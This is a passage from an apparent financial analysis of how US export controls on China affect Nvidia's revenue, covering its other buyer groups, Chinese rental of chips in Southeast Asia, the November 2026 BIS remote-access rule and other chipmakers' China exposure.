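The 25% import tariff helps explain why a blocked sale costs Nvidia little, because it reduces the profit on each sale. A chip that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make earns the usual 75% margin. If the tariff applies to the full price and Nvidia cannot pass it on, the cost doubles to $50 and the margin falls to 50%. Nvidia has not published its margin on these sales. It could be higher if the tariff applies to a lower import value, or lower if the older chip sells at a discount.

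If a Chinese order would displace another customer's order of the same value, Nvidia earns either $50 on the Chinese sale or $75 on the other, so blocking the Chinese sale raises its profit by $25. If the Chinese order would use spare capacity, blocking it costs Nvidia $50. Denial can therefore raise a supplier's profits during a shortage. Counting only the revenue lost from blocked sales misses this gain.

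On the same assumption, the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the October quarter earned about $1.2 billion of gross profit. Nvidia's total gross profit that quarter was about $87 billion, so the sales contributed a little over 1%. That small share makes it more plausible that Nvidia stopped the shipments to avoid trouble in Washington.

### Whether Chinese buyers would raise prices

The formula counts units and assumes that the price stays the same. In an auction, more bidders for a fixed number of chips push the price up, so a seller can lose money by excluding some bidders even when it sells every chip.

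In the first row of the table, the seller has 100 chips, 120 orders from other customers and 15 from China. Suppose each 1% price increase makes buyers withdraw 1% of their original orders. With China closed, the price has to rise by about 17% to bring 120 orders down to 100. With China open, it has to rise by about 26% to bring 135 down to 100. Denial would therefore cost the seller about 7% of its revenue, even though it sells 100 chips either way.

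Nvidia, however, rations its chips instead of auctioning them. It sets a price, takes more orders than it can fill and decides who waits. Nvidia states in its filing for the April quarter that its prices generally do not move with short-term changes in its costs. The November call supported this. According to the German article *Nvidia Aktie*, Nvidia was still filling existing orders on old terms, and new prices would apply only from the next fiscal year.

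Nvidia's gross margin also suggests that it isn't charging whatever the market would bear. If it were, the margin should have widened as the shortage grew. Instead, the company expects it to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, as memory costs rise faster than its prices. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* mentions price increases of more than 15% for AI servers in some cases, but attributes them to memory costs. Kress said in December that Nvidia had absorbed some of its suppliers' price increases and passed others on in the price of Rubin.

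Chinese buyers could still have improved Nvidia's position in ways that list prices do not reflect. A seller with more buyers waiting can insist on faster payment or be more selective about which customers it finances. In the July quarter, however, Nvidia's average collection time rose from 45 days to 60 because it gave certain large customers longer to pay. Alibaba and Tencent might have accepted stricter terms, but no published figure shows what that would have been worth.

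The price effect will matter more if Nvidia begins to charge closer to what customers would pay, but its forecasts show no sign of this happening soon. Even after the price increases take effect, it expects a margin of 72% to 73% in FY28, below the 75% it earned in July 2026, so the new prices would not fully make up for the rise in costs, let alone capture the value of a queue worth tens of billions of dollars.

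## The buyers outside China: cloud companies, AI labs, Gulf states and national projects

Blocked Chinese sales cost Nvidia little as long as other customers want more chips than it can make. How long that lasts depends on who these customers are and how firmly they are committed to buying. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, up 71% from a year earlier, while all other customers, from neoclouds to carmakers, bought $47.5 billion, up 195%, according to Tom's Hardware.

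Sales to hyperscalers and other buyers total $107.6 billion, up about $56 billion from the $51.2 billion that Nvidia reported for the same quarter of 2025. That quarterly increase is more than the $50 billion that Huang thought China could be worth in a whole year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Sales to hyperscalers rose by about $25 billion and sales to the other buyers by about $31 billion, so each group's growth was at least twice Huang's quarterly figure for China.

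A stricter comparison gives a similar result. If China had kept its FY25 share of Nvidia's sales, it would have bought almost $20 billion a quarter in the first half of FY27, and the growth of either group still exceeds that. Whether this growth replaces the lost Chinese sales also depends on how many chips Nvidia can make, but both groups are large enough to matter.

### Hyperscalers

Kress said in August that capital expenditure by the five largest hyperscalers would reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to FactSet. The companies' own forecasts support the first number. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected them at the end of October:

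| Company | 2026 capex forecast, January | 2026 capex forecast, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | more than $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | more than $640bn | $720–740bn |

That leaves $60 billion to $80 billion for the fifth company, presumably Oracle. The totals also depend on what they include. A July estimate near $800 billion included customer prepayments and finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its forecast may not cover the same months as the others.

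To meet their forecasts, Alphabet needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, up from $51 billion in the third, and Meta needs to spend $49 billion to $59 billion, up from $35 billion. Late buildings or chips could push some of that spending into 2027. Microsoft has already cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity to it, not because demand weakened.

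The companies have not given spending figures for 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects capital expenditure to "increase significantly", according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Kress's $1.3 trillion is therefore at the high end.

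Nvidia does not seem to need the full $1.3 trillion of spending to meet its forecast. If its revenue reaches $742 billion in FY28 and data centres keep their 93% share, data-centre revenue will be about $690 billion. Kress expects customers other than hyperscalers to provide roughly half of that, which leaves about $345 billion from hyperscalers. That is 27% of $1.3 trillion, 30% of Bank of America's figure and 35% of $1 trillion. In the latest quarter, Nvidia's hyperscale sales equalled about 29% of spending by the four companies in the table. If spending matches Bank of America's figure, Nvidia could therefore meet its forecast with about its present share. At $1 trillion it would need a larger share, while Google and others build more of their own chips.

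Hyperscalers' demand is firmer than any other group's because they have profitable businesses and have already signed long contracts. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capital expenditure for 2026, though these cover energy and other supplies as well as chips. Amazon's AWS is deploying an additional 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and mid-2028. Nvidia says it receives about $25 billion for a gigawatt of Blackwell capacity. A gigawatt runs about half a million of the chips, so Nvidia receives about $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and networking. At that price, AWS would spend about $100 billion over two years. This agreement alone would bring in about as much each year as Huang's whole Chinese market.

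The weak point is free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid its running costs and capital expenditure. For the four companies combined, it fell to $62 billion over the past year from $209 billion a year earlier, and it was negative in the latest quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026) reported that Amazon used up $7.6 billion in the quarter, after generating $14.8 billion in the same quarter of 2025. These companies can borrow, but they can no longer pay for much more growth out of what they earn. They could also cut spending sharply without endangering their main businesses, which would be harder for a company that only rents out chips.

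### AI labs

Nvidia doesn't report sales to AI labs separately, but Kress estimated that the major labs would account for about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre revenue for FY27 should be about $390 billion, so the labs' share would be close to $60 billion, which is more than Huang's figure for China.

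Nvidia's forecast for next year also depends heavily on the labs. Kress expects a quarter of Nvidia's business to come from labs it backs financially, which would be about $185 billion in FY28. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same companies, but if they roughly do, the labs' purchases would triple and account for about $125 billion of the $318 billion in revenue growth that Nvidia expects.

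OpenAI alone has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. At $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, the range Nvidia gives for Blackwell and Rubin, these commitments would be worth $300 billion to $480 billion. OpenAI has spread the deployments over the years to 2030 and could delay or cancel some of the planned ones.

Kress said in August that the labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support" and lacked the credit ratings to secure data centres on their own. They pay for computing with fast-growing revenue and investors' money, so their demand, though strong, depends on investors and lenders remaining willing to fund them. The same applies to smaller AI companies. Venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, against $265 billion in all of 2025, and Kress said that AI companies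 spend roughly 70% of such funding on computing.

The labs' importance also makes the cloud companies' order books less reassuring. The cloud industry's backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts rose from about $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. The value of those contracts depends on the customers' ability to pay, so when the customer is an AI lab, a hyperscaler that looks very safe to Nvidia carries some of the lab's risk.

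### Neoclouds and ordinary businesses

Neoclouds seem to account for most of the $47.5 billion that Nvidia sold outside the hyperscale group. Kress expected them to end 2026 with 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. At $25 billion per gigawatt, the additional 5 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $125 billion. The non-hyperscale group bought about $120 billion in the first three quarters of FY27 and should reach at least $165 billion for the year, so neoclouds would make up around three-quarters of the year's total. This estimate is rough, since chips arrive some time before a data centre opens and not every neocloud uses only Nvidia's.

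Some of this demand comes from the hyperscalers, which Kress said were buying capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own data centres. In its accounts, Nvidia classifies a neocloud that rents chips to Microsoft separately from the hyperscalers, but the neocloud's orders depend on Microsoft's plans. If hyperscalers decided they had enough capacity, they could let these rental contracts expire before shutting down any of their own.

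Neoclouds are the least secure of the large buyers. They have few other businesses to fall back on, and lenders typically want a long-term tenant in place before they will finance a building. Nvidia has helped some of them by promising to pay for part of their capacity. These commitments fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But 'Disciplined'*. Sales to neoclouds kept rising while this support shrank, which is mildly encouraging.

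Businesses that buy systems for their own buildings are a much smaller market. Over the twelve months to July 2026, Nvidia's sales of such systems came to $8 billion in the automotive industry and $7 billion in financial services, manufacturing and health care combined. These customers use the chips themselves, so their demand depends less on the rental market. But the $15 billion total is less than a third of Huang's figure for China, and well below the $25 billion that Chinese customers spent in FY25.

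### What Nvidia counts as sovereign AI

Nvidia says its sovereign AI business is growing faster than almost anything else it sells. Kress said in August that it had grown 35% between the April and July quarters and more than tripled in a year, but she gave no dollar figure. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reported that sovereign revenue had more than tripled again in the October results. In August of the previous year, Nvidia had said it was on track for more than $20 billion of sovereign revenue in FY26. If it met that target and the tripling holds for the whole of FY27, this year's total would be about $60 billion, more than a third of Nvidia's data-centre sales outside the hyperscale group.

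Regional cloud companies, rather than governments, place most "sovereign" orders. Kress said that Nvidia makes these sales "primarily through the regional neoclouds", and her examples of regional demand included Firebird in Armenia, Yotta and Neysa in India, Firmus in Australia and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia. A government can help such a company by giving it land and electricity, which Kress said countries would never do for a foreign hyperscaler. The company then buys the chips and finds tenants.

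So the figure probably combines supercomputers that governments paid for with private data centres that have official support. Nvidia hasn't published a definition precise enough to separate them. A sale also counts as sovereign based on who builds the data centre, not who rents it, and some of the tenants in Southeast Asia are Chinese companies. The tripling is good evidence that data centres are spreading to more countries, but much weaker evidence that government budgets would keep Nvidia's sales up if private customers stopped buying.

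### Chips promised and licensed for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia made the largest announcements of any governments outside the United States and China. They have cheap energy and a lot of capital, and they strongly want to reduce their dependence on oil. They have also needed US licences for advanced AI chips since 2023, so they are a good case for distinguishing what buyers have announced from what they have received.

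During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Nvidia and HUMAIN, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns, announced plans for data centres of up to 500 megawatts with several hundred thousand chips over five years. The first phase was to use 18,000 Blackwell chips. On the same trip, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE would take 1 gigawatt of it and open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that a new Saudi agreement covered 400,000 to 600,000 more GPUs over three years.

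At $50,000 per chip, the UAE's full allowance would be worth $25 billion a year and the Saudi agreement up to $10 billion. On paper, the two together would equal about 70% of Huang's estimate for China.

The licences were much smaller than the announced plans. The first approvals for the UAE in autumn 2025 went to American companies. Microsoft said it had received permission in September to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip two generations older than Blackwell. Each Blackwell chip has the computing power of several A100s, so the actual number of chips was several times lower. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of the most advanced Blackwell chips. Those 70,000 chips would be worth about $3.5 billion, a tenth of one year's purchases under the announced plans.

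| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 500,000 chips a year (preliminary agreement) | up to 600,000 more chips over three years |
| Approximate value per year | $25bn | up to $10bn |
| Licensed to the national company, November 2025 | up to 35,000 chips for G42 | up to 35,000 chips for HUMAIN |
| Approximate value of that licence | $1.75bn | $1.75bn |

Deliveries are harder to trace than agreements, because companies publicise agreements but rarely disclose shipments. One exception is Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Even at $25,000 per A100-equivalent, which is certainly too high, those chips would be worth only about half a billion dollars.

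Washington attached conditions to the approvals. G42 and HUMAIN had to meet security and reporting requirements meant to keep the chips away from China. The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it builds at home. The US government obtained this promise, which has little to do with security, in return for approving chip sales, and the pace of those sales depended partly on the investment's progress.

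BIS went further in July 2026 and waived the licence requirement for the UAE government and certain companies there. Sales to them can now grow faster than under a fixed quota, but any dollar estimate would be a guess.

The announcements had not mentioned the risk of attack. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Owners who expect more attacks may have to pay more for insurance and protection or build new data centres elsewhere. The July approval suggests that Washington did not see the war as a reason to hold back chips. Nvidia's sovereign sales kept growing after the strikes, but they cover too many countries to show whether Gulf projects slowed.

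A delay in Gulf sales currently costs Nvidia little, because other customers are waiting for the chips. Many of the Gulf's chips are also not additional business. If Microsoft buys them for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, they count as hyperscale sales and as part of Microsoft's capital expenditure. Under the preliminary UAE agreement, as Reuters described it, only about 100,000 chips a year, worth $5 billion, would go to G42.

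Where Gulf buyers do add to demand, the extra sales depend on the Commerce Department, which also blocks sales to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore reduce the cost of the China restrictions by relaxing those on the Gulf. But a future administration worried about chips leaking to China through the Gulf could tighten both at once, so if Nvidia counted on Gulf sales to replace its lost China sales, it would still depend on Washington's decisions.

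### National projects in Japan, South Korea, Europe and India

Projects in allied countries face less political risk, but they are smaller. South Korea has one of the clearest plans. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that the government and four companies, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, would deploy more than 260,000 of its GPUs. At $50,000 each, they would be worth about $13 billion, spread over several years. Nvidia sells that much to hyperscalers in less than three weeks. LG is also working with Nvidia, but Kress gave no quantities for it in August.

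In Japan, Nvidia announced a partnership in July 2026 with Noetra, which it calls the country's national AI company. Noetra plans to build a data centre and use it to develop open models, which others can download and adapt, for robots and other uses. Kress said that Europe had unveiled a record 35 new supercomputers with Nvidia chips. That number is a poor guide to revenue, because a university machine may have a few hundred chips and an AI company's cluster hundreds of thousands. "Unveiled" may also include machines that have been announced but not yet installed.

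India's government pays part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private providers, rather than building one large facility. Those providers had offered about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025. Not all were new Nvidia chips, but even if they had been, they would have cost less than $2 billion. Yotta and Neysa may buy far more than that for commercial customers, and Nvidia's sovereign figure may well include those sales.

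Governments can keep buying when private investors pull back, and they sometimes spend more in a recession, so orders for these projects are firmer than neocloud orders. But the projects also have fixed budgets and slow procurement. Those with published quantities total perhaps $15 billion over several years, so they would only partly offset a fall in private orders.

### Which buyers could replace China on their own

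At their present size, only the hyperscalers and neoclouds buy enough to replace the Chinese market that Huang described. The figures below overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Buyers | Approximate Nvidia sales | How firm the demand is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers | $240bn a year at the October quarter's rate | Long contracts and large profits, but little free cash |
| All other data-centre buyers | $190bn a year at the same rate | Mostly neoclouds, which depend on tenants and lenders |
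| AI labs, through the groups above | $60bn in 2026 | Fast-growing revenue, but dependent on outside money |
| Sovereign AI, by Nvidia's count | perhaps $60bn in FY27 | Mixes public projects and private neoclouds |
| Businesses' own systems | $15bn over a year in four industries | Steady but small |
| UAE and Saudi plans | up to $35bn a year announced | Depends on US permission |

The hyperscalers are the strongest candidates to replace Chinese buyers. On the estimates above, their purchases from Nvidia would rise from about $225 billion in FY27 to about $345 billion in FY28. They could buy $50 billion less than planned and still increase their orders by about $70 billion. Neoclouds also have enough demand, but they may need the seller's help to get loans, whereas Chinese buyers like Alibaba and Tencent have large businesses of their own.

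No other group could close the gap alone. Most of the sales that Nvidia counts as sovereign go through neoclouds, though its count might make sovereign buyers appear able to do so. The Gulf's plans would cover about 70% of the gap if they all went ahead, but the November 2025 licences covered only a small fraction of those plans.

Nvidia's several groups of buyers protect it less than they appear to in the table, because they would probably cut back together. If investors stopped funding AI labs, the labs would rent less from both hyperscalers and neoclouds, and those companies would need fewer chips. If hyperscalers cut their planned FY28 purchases by about 15%, Nvidia would lose as much revenue as Huang expected from China in a year.

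## Chinese demand inside the sales to other countries

When a Malaysian data-centre operator buys Nvidia chips and rents them by remote access to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, Nvidia records a sale to a customer outside China. For years US controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but left them largely free to rent them. Many of the operators' orders would disappear if their Chinese tenants left, so some of the neocloud and sovereign sales that seem to replace the Chinese market depend on Chinese demand. Operators rarely name their tenants, so all estimates of that demand are indirect.

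### How much computing Chinese companies rent abroad

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Institute's total includes the chips that China makes, legal imports, smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* puts rented capacity at 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 (22%) and 2.8 million of a forecast 8.8 million in 2027 (32%).

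Analysts use H100 equivalents to add up different kinds of chip. They divide each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which ignores differences in memory and software. ChinaTalk's April 2026 newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, of which Chinese companies rented more than a third. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the rented share to about a fifth.

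The estimates of rented compute differ less in quantity than in share of China's total. A third of ChinaTalk's April total is a little under 1 million H100 equivalents, the Institute's figure is 1 million, and ChinaTalk's November figure is roughly 1.2 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of the share fell because its estimate of China's total rose.

This agreement is not strong confirmation, because none of the researchers had the rental contracts. ChinaTalk named remote access as one of the two main causes of uncertainty in its April count, and was confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute also called for tighter limits on Chinese access to foreign clouds, and a high estimate supports that case.

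Nvidia receives about $50,000 for a Blackwell chip, which counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the 1 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent would be worth about $20 billion in sales, and somewhat more if many of them are older Hopper chips. The further 1.8 million that the Institute expected in 2027 would be worth about $36 billion, or less if operators bought Rubin systems, which should provide more computing per dollar. The $36 billion is almost three-quarters of Huang's $50 billion estimate for China and about 5% of the revenue Nvidia expects in FY28.

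### Tenants, invoices and customs records

The investment bank Natixis estimated that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a known Chinese owner or tenant, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. Malaysia and Thailand were both above 45%, and Singapore was at about 15%.

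Natixis counted all data-centre capacity, some of which has little to do with advanced AI chips. Industry sources told The Straits Times (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that Malaysian sites also run social media and online shopping services. The Chinese share of rented AI chips could therefore be higher or lower than 32%.

Loans are more direct evidence that some chip orders depended on rent from Chinese customers. When the United States restricted remote access in November 2026, lenders put on hold a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that the Singapore company Aolani Cloud planned to rent to ByteDance. They also began reviewing a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centers, which serves ByteDance from Malaysia, according to Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), a summary of Financial Times and Bloomberg reports. Natixis cited a cost model in which an operator that borrows most of the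 price of a Blackwell cluster must rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Losing one large tenant can therefore turn a profit into a loss.

The Institute for Progress also estimated that the Singapore operator Megaspeed rented about 86,000 GPUs to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, according to Aaj Tak's *US-चीन के बीच अब छिड़ा चिप वॉर, 5 देशों पर बैन*. At $25,000 to $50,000 each, those chips would have cost about $2 billion to $4 billion. The US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 24 November over alleged diversion of chips to China. The company had earlier denied wrongdoing.

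Nvidia seems to have known that some of its customers relied heavily on Chinese tenants. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported in early November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia would have had little reason to set this condition if Chinese tenants had provided only a small part of the providers' revenue. A provider could still meet it while earning up to 49% of its revenue from China.

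Nvidia's invoices are weaker evidence of hidden Chinese demand. In one quarter of 2025 it billed $10.2 billion through Singapore, more than a fifth of its revenue, but that figure reflects only the billing address, and Nvidia said it mostly shipped the goods elsewhere. Either an American or a Chinese cloud company could have ordered through a Singapore office. Nvidia now reports revenue by customer headquarters instead, but that still doesn't show who rents computing capacity from a Singaporean or Malaysian buyer.

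*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwan's export statistics with China's import statistics to estimate the value of servers that physically entered China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, and China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. China reported 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reported sending there. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which the article says only AI machines could explain. It estimates that this trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

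The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence, and an average price cannot identify the chips inside a particular machine. The $11 billion is the value of whole servers, so Nvidia received only part of it. But it leaves out goods re-exported from the United States and chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, so it would come on top of the rental estimates. Even if Nvidia had received all $11 billion, that would be less than 3% of its FY27 revenue.

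### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released its rule on remote access to GPUs on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said that Chinese companies should not be able to get around the limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. Because BIS regulates exports, the rule works mainly through the companies that supply the chips.

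A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million total processing performance to companies headquartered in, or with a parent company in, China or another restricted country. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also equals about 300 Blackwell chips, which would cost roughly $15 million. The loan to Aolani alone could have bought more than 30 times as much hardware.

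Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The rule also covers a non-Chinese company that rents computing to train models for a Chinese one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. An operator that already owns the chips needs permission before it takes on a large Chinese tenant, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers do not need a licence if the tenant uses the computing only to recommend products or posts, but they must give BIS details of the arrangement. Chinese internet companies may therefore keep some of their rented capacity.

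The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese tenants. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor could not. The exemption does not cover the limit on renting, so Microsoft's supplier would still need a licence if it knew that the site would rent a large cluster to Alibaba.

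Data centres that already rented large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the "significant volume" of computing above which an existing operator must apply, though the 12 million threshold is the likely guide. BIS has not said what happens to an operator that applies but gets no licence within the 90 days. It will decide applications case by case and has not published its criteria.

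The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), BIS has few powers there because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. ChinaTalk noted that a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia is outside the rule, but expected the government to clarify this.

### Forecast losses and Nvidia's reply

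If Chinese tenants have to leave and Nvidia still sells as many chips at similar prices, other customers have replaced Chinese demand in that part of its business. If its sales fall instead, Nvidia was still relying on Chinese customers after it lost most of its direct sales to China.

UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri estimated that up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue is at risk from export controls, according to the German article *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*. Ten percent would be about $42 billion of FY27 revenue or $74 billion of the revenue Nvidia expects in FY28. Jefferies thinks the rule could cost $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Press reports of the two forecasts don't include the methods behind them.

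The rental estimates suggest how Jefferies could have reached such a high figure. Chinese tenants might have used $36 billion of new chips in 2027, which is below Jefferies' range. But operators that lose those tenants may also sell chips they already own, and Freedom Bunker reported an unusually large number of used Blackwell systems for sale after the rule came out. If operators sold the entire $20 billion stock and every used chip replaced a new one, the total effect would be about $56 billion, which is within the range. This is an extreme case because some operators will find new tenants.

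Kress replied that the queue for newer chips such as Rubin would absorb any effect on revenue, according to The Vanguard USA, and that the exposed cloud providers were largely finding other demand, according to The Business Times. Even the lower estimate of unmet demand for FY28, $58 billion, would just cover the extreme case, $56 billion.

Nvidia raised its growth forecast for FY28 the day after BIS released the rule. This is weaker support for Kress's reply than it seems, because the forecast reflects how much Nvidia expects to be able to supply. Losing Chinese tenants would shorten the queue of buyers, but it would reduce revenue only if the queue ran out.

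Early evidence from Southeast Asia does not settle the disagreement either. Dell and Supermicro told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that they could not ship servers already on order, according to Freedom Bunker. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) described the suspension as temporary. The suspension also held up orders with no connection to China, so a fall in sales to the region this winter would overstate how much of the business depended on Chinese tenants.

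### What later filings would have to show

Nvidia's results for the quarter to January 2027 will come too soon for a fair test, because the 90-day period ends in mid-February. The first quarter to fall entirely after the deadline ends in July 2027. The table shows what Nvidia's accounts would probably contain if Nvidia is right and if Jefferies is right, assuming supply grows as planned.

| Item in Nvidia's accounts | If other customers take the chips | If Jefferies is right |
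| --- | --- | --- |
| FY28 revenue | about $742bn, up 75% | $680–698bn, up 60–65% |
| Sales to data-centre customers other than hyperscalers | keep growing from $47.5bn a quarter | about $11–15bn a quarter lower than they would have been |
| Inventory of finished chips | grows no faster than sales | grows faster than sales, perhaps with new charges |
| Promises to pay for neoclouds' capacity | stay near $32bn or fall | may rise as Nvidia helps operators that lost tenants |

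Total revenue may not show who was right, because a forecast beat could hide much of the loss. If Jefferies is right, the loss would be about 6% to 8% of an average FY28 quarter, and Nvidia beat its forecast for the October 2026 quarter by 5% even without its licensed sales to China. Sales to customers other than hyperscalers would be more informative, since those customers probably include most of the exposed operators. A sharp rise in Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds would weaken its case even if revenue held up, because Nvidia would be supporting the demand with its own money.

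Nvidia's accounts do not show where its chips end up. Libnanews' *Nvidia* reported that three direct customers, which may be server makers, provided about 36% of revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia could settle much of the question by publishing its sales by data centre location and the share of those data centres' capacity that Chinese companies rented before and after the rule.

Steady revenue would also be weak evidence if BIS approved most applications, because the Chinese tenants could stay where they were. ChinaTalk doubted that the Commerce Department would enforce the rule firmly after Trump had pressed for Huang's return. BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year, and the number it approves will show how many Chinese tenants it allowed to stay. Chinese companies could also move their rentals to data centres in the United States. Nvidia would then report stronger American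 demand even though Chinese companies were still using the chips.

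## Chip and equipment makers other than Nvidia

No company has gained more from the AI buildout than Nvidia, so other suppliers may find it harder to replace lost Chinese sales. Their dependence on China varies widely. In the 2025 financial year, China provided 7% of revenue at the memory chip maker Micron and 46% at the phone chip designer Qualcomm.

### China's share of each company's revenue

The table uses 2025 financial years, except for Applied Materials, a toolmaker (a company that makes machines for chip factories), whose figures are for its latest quarter. AMD's regional sales come from edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting* and Qualcomm's from edgar.tools' *Segment Information* (2025), which reproduce company filings. Micron's come from Stock Analysis' *Micron Technology, Inc. (MU)*, and Intel's from Medici List's summary of the company's annual report. Applied's China share comes from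 The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026), and its total sales from Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

| Company | Period | Total revenue | Change in a year | China's share | What counts as China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | Year to December 2025 | $34.6bn | +34% | 22% | Sales billed to mainland China or Hong Kong |
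| Intel | Year to December 2025 | $52.9bn | −0.5% | 24% | Sales billed to mainland China or Hong Kong |
| Micron | Year to August 2025 | $37.4bn | +49% | 7% | Mainland China only |
| Qualcomm | Year to September 2025 | $44.3bn | +14% | 46% | Customers with headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong |
| Applied Materials | Quarter to October 2026 | $10.4bn | +53% | 25% | Products shipped to factories in China |

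These definitions make the shares hard to compare. AMD's figures are based on billing location, so its China share would leave out any Chinese company invoiced in Singapore, where AMD billed $4.3 billion in 2025. Qualcomm goes by customers' headquarters, as Nvidia now does, so its 46% includes chips in phones that Chinese brands sell abroad. Micron's share rises to 10% if it includes the $1.1 billion from Hong Kong that Bullfincher's *Micron Technology's Revenue by Region* lists separately. Applied's share includes tools for foreign-owned factories in China.

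The other large American toolmakers, Lam Research and KLA, each earned about a third of their revenue in China in the year to June 2025. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. China accounts for about 20% of its sales this year, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

### How AI spending reaches each company

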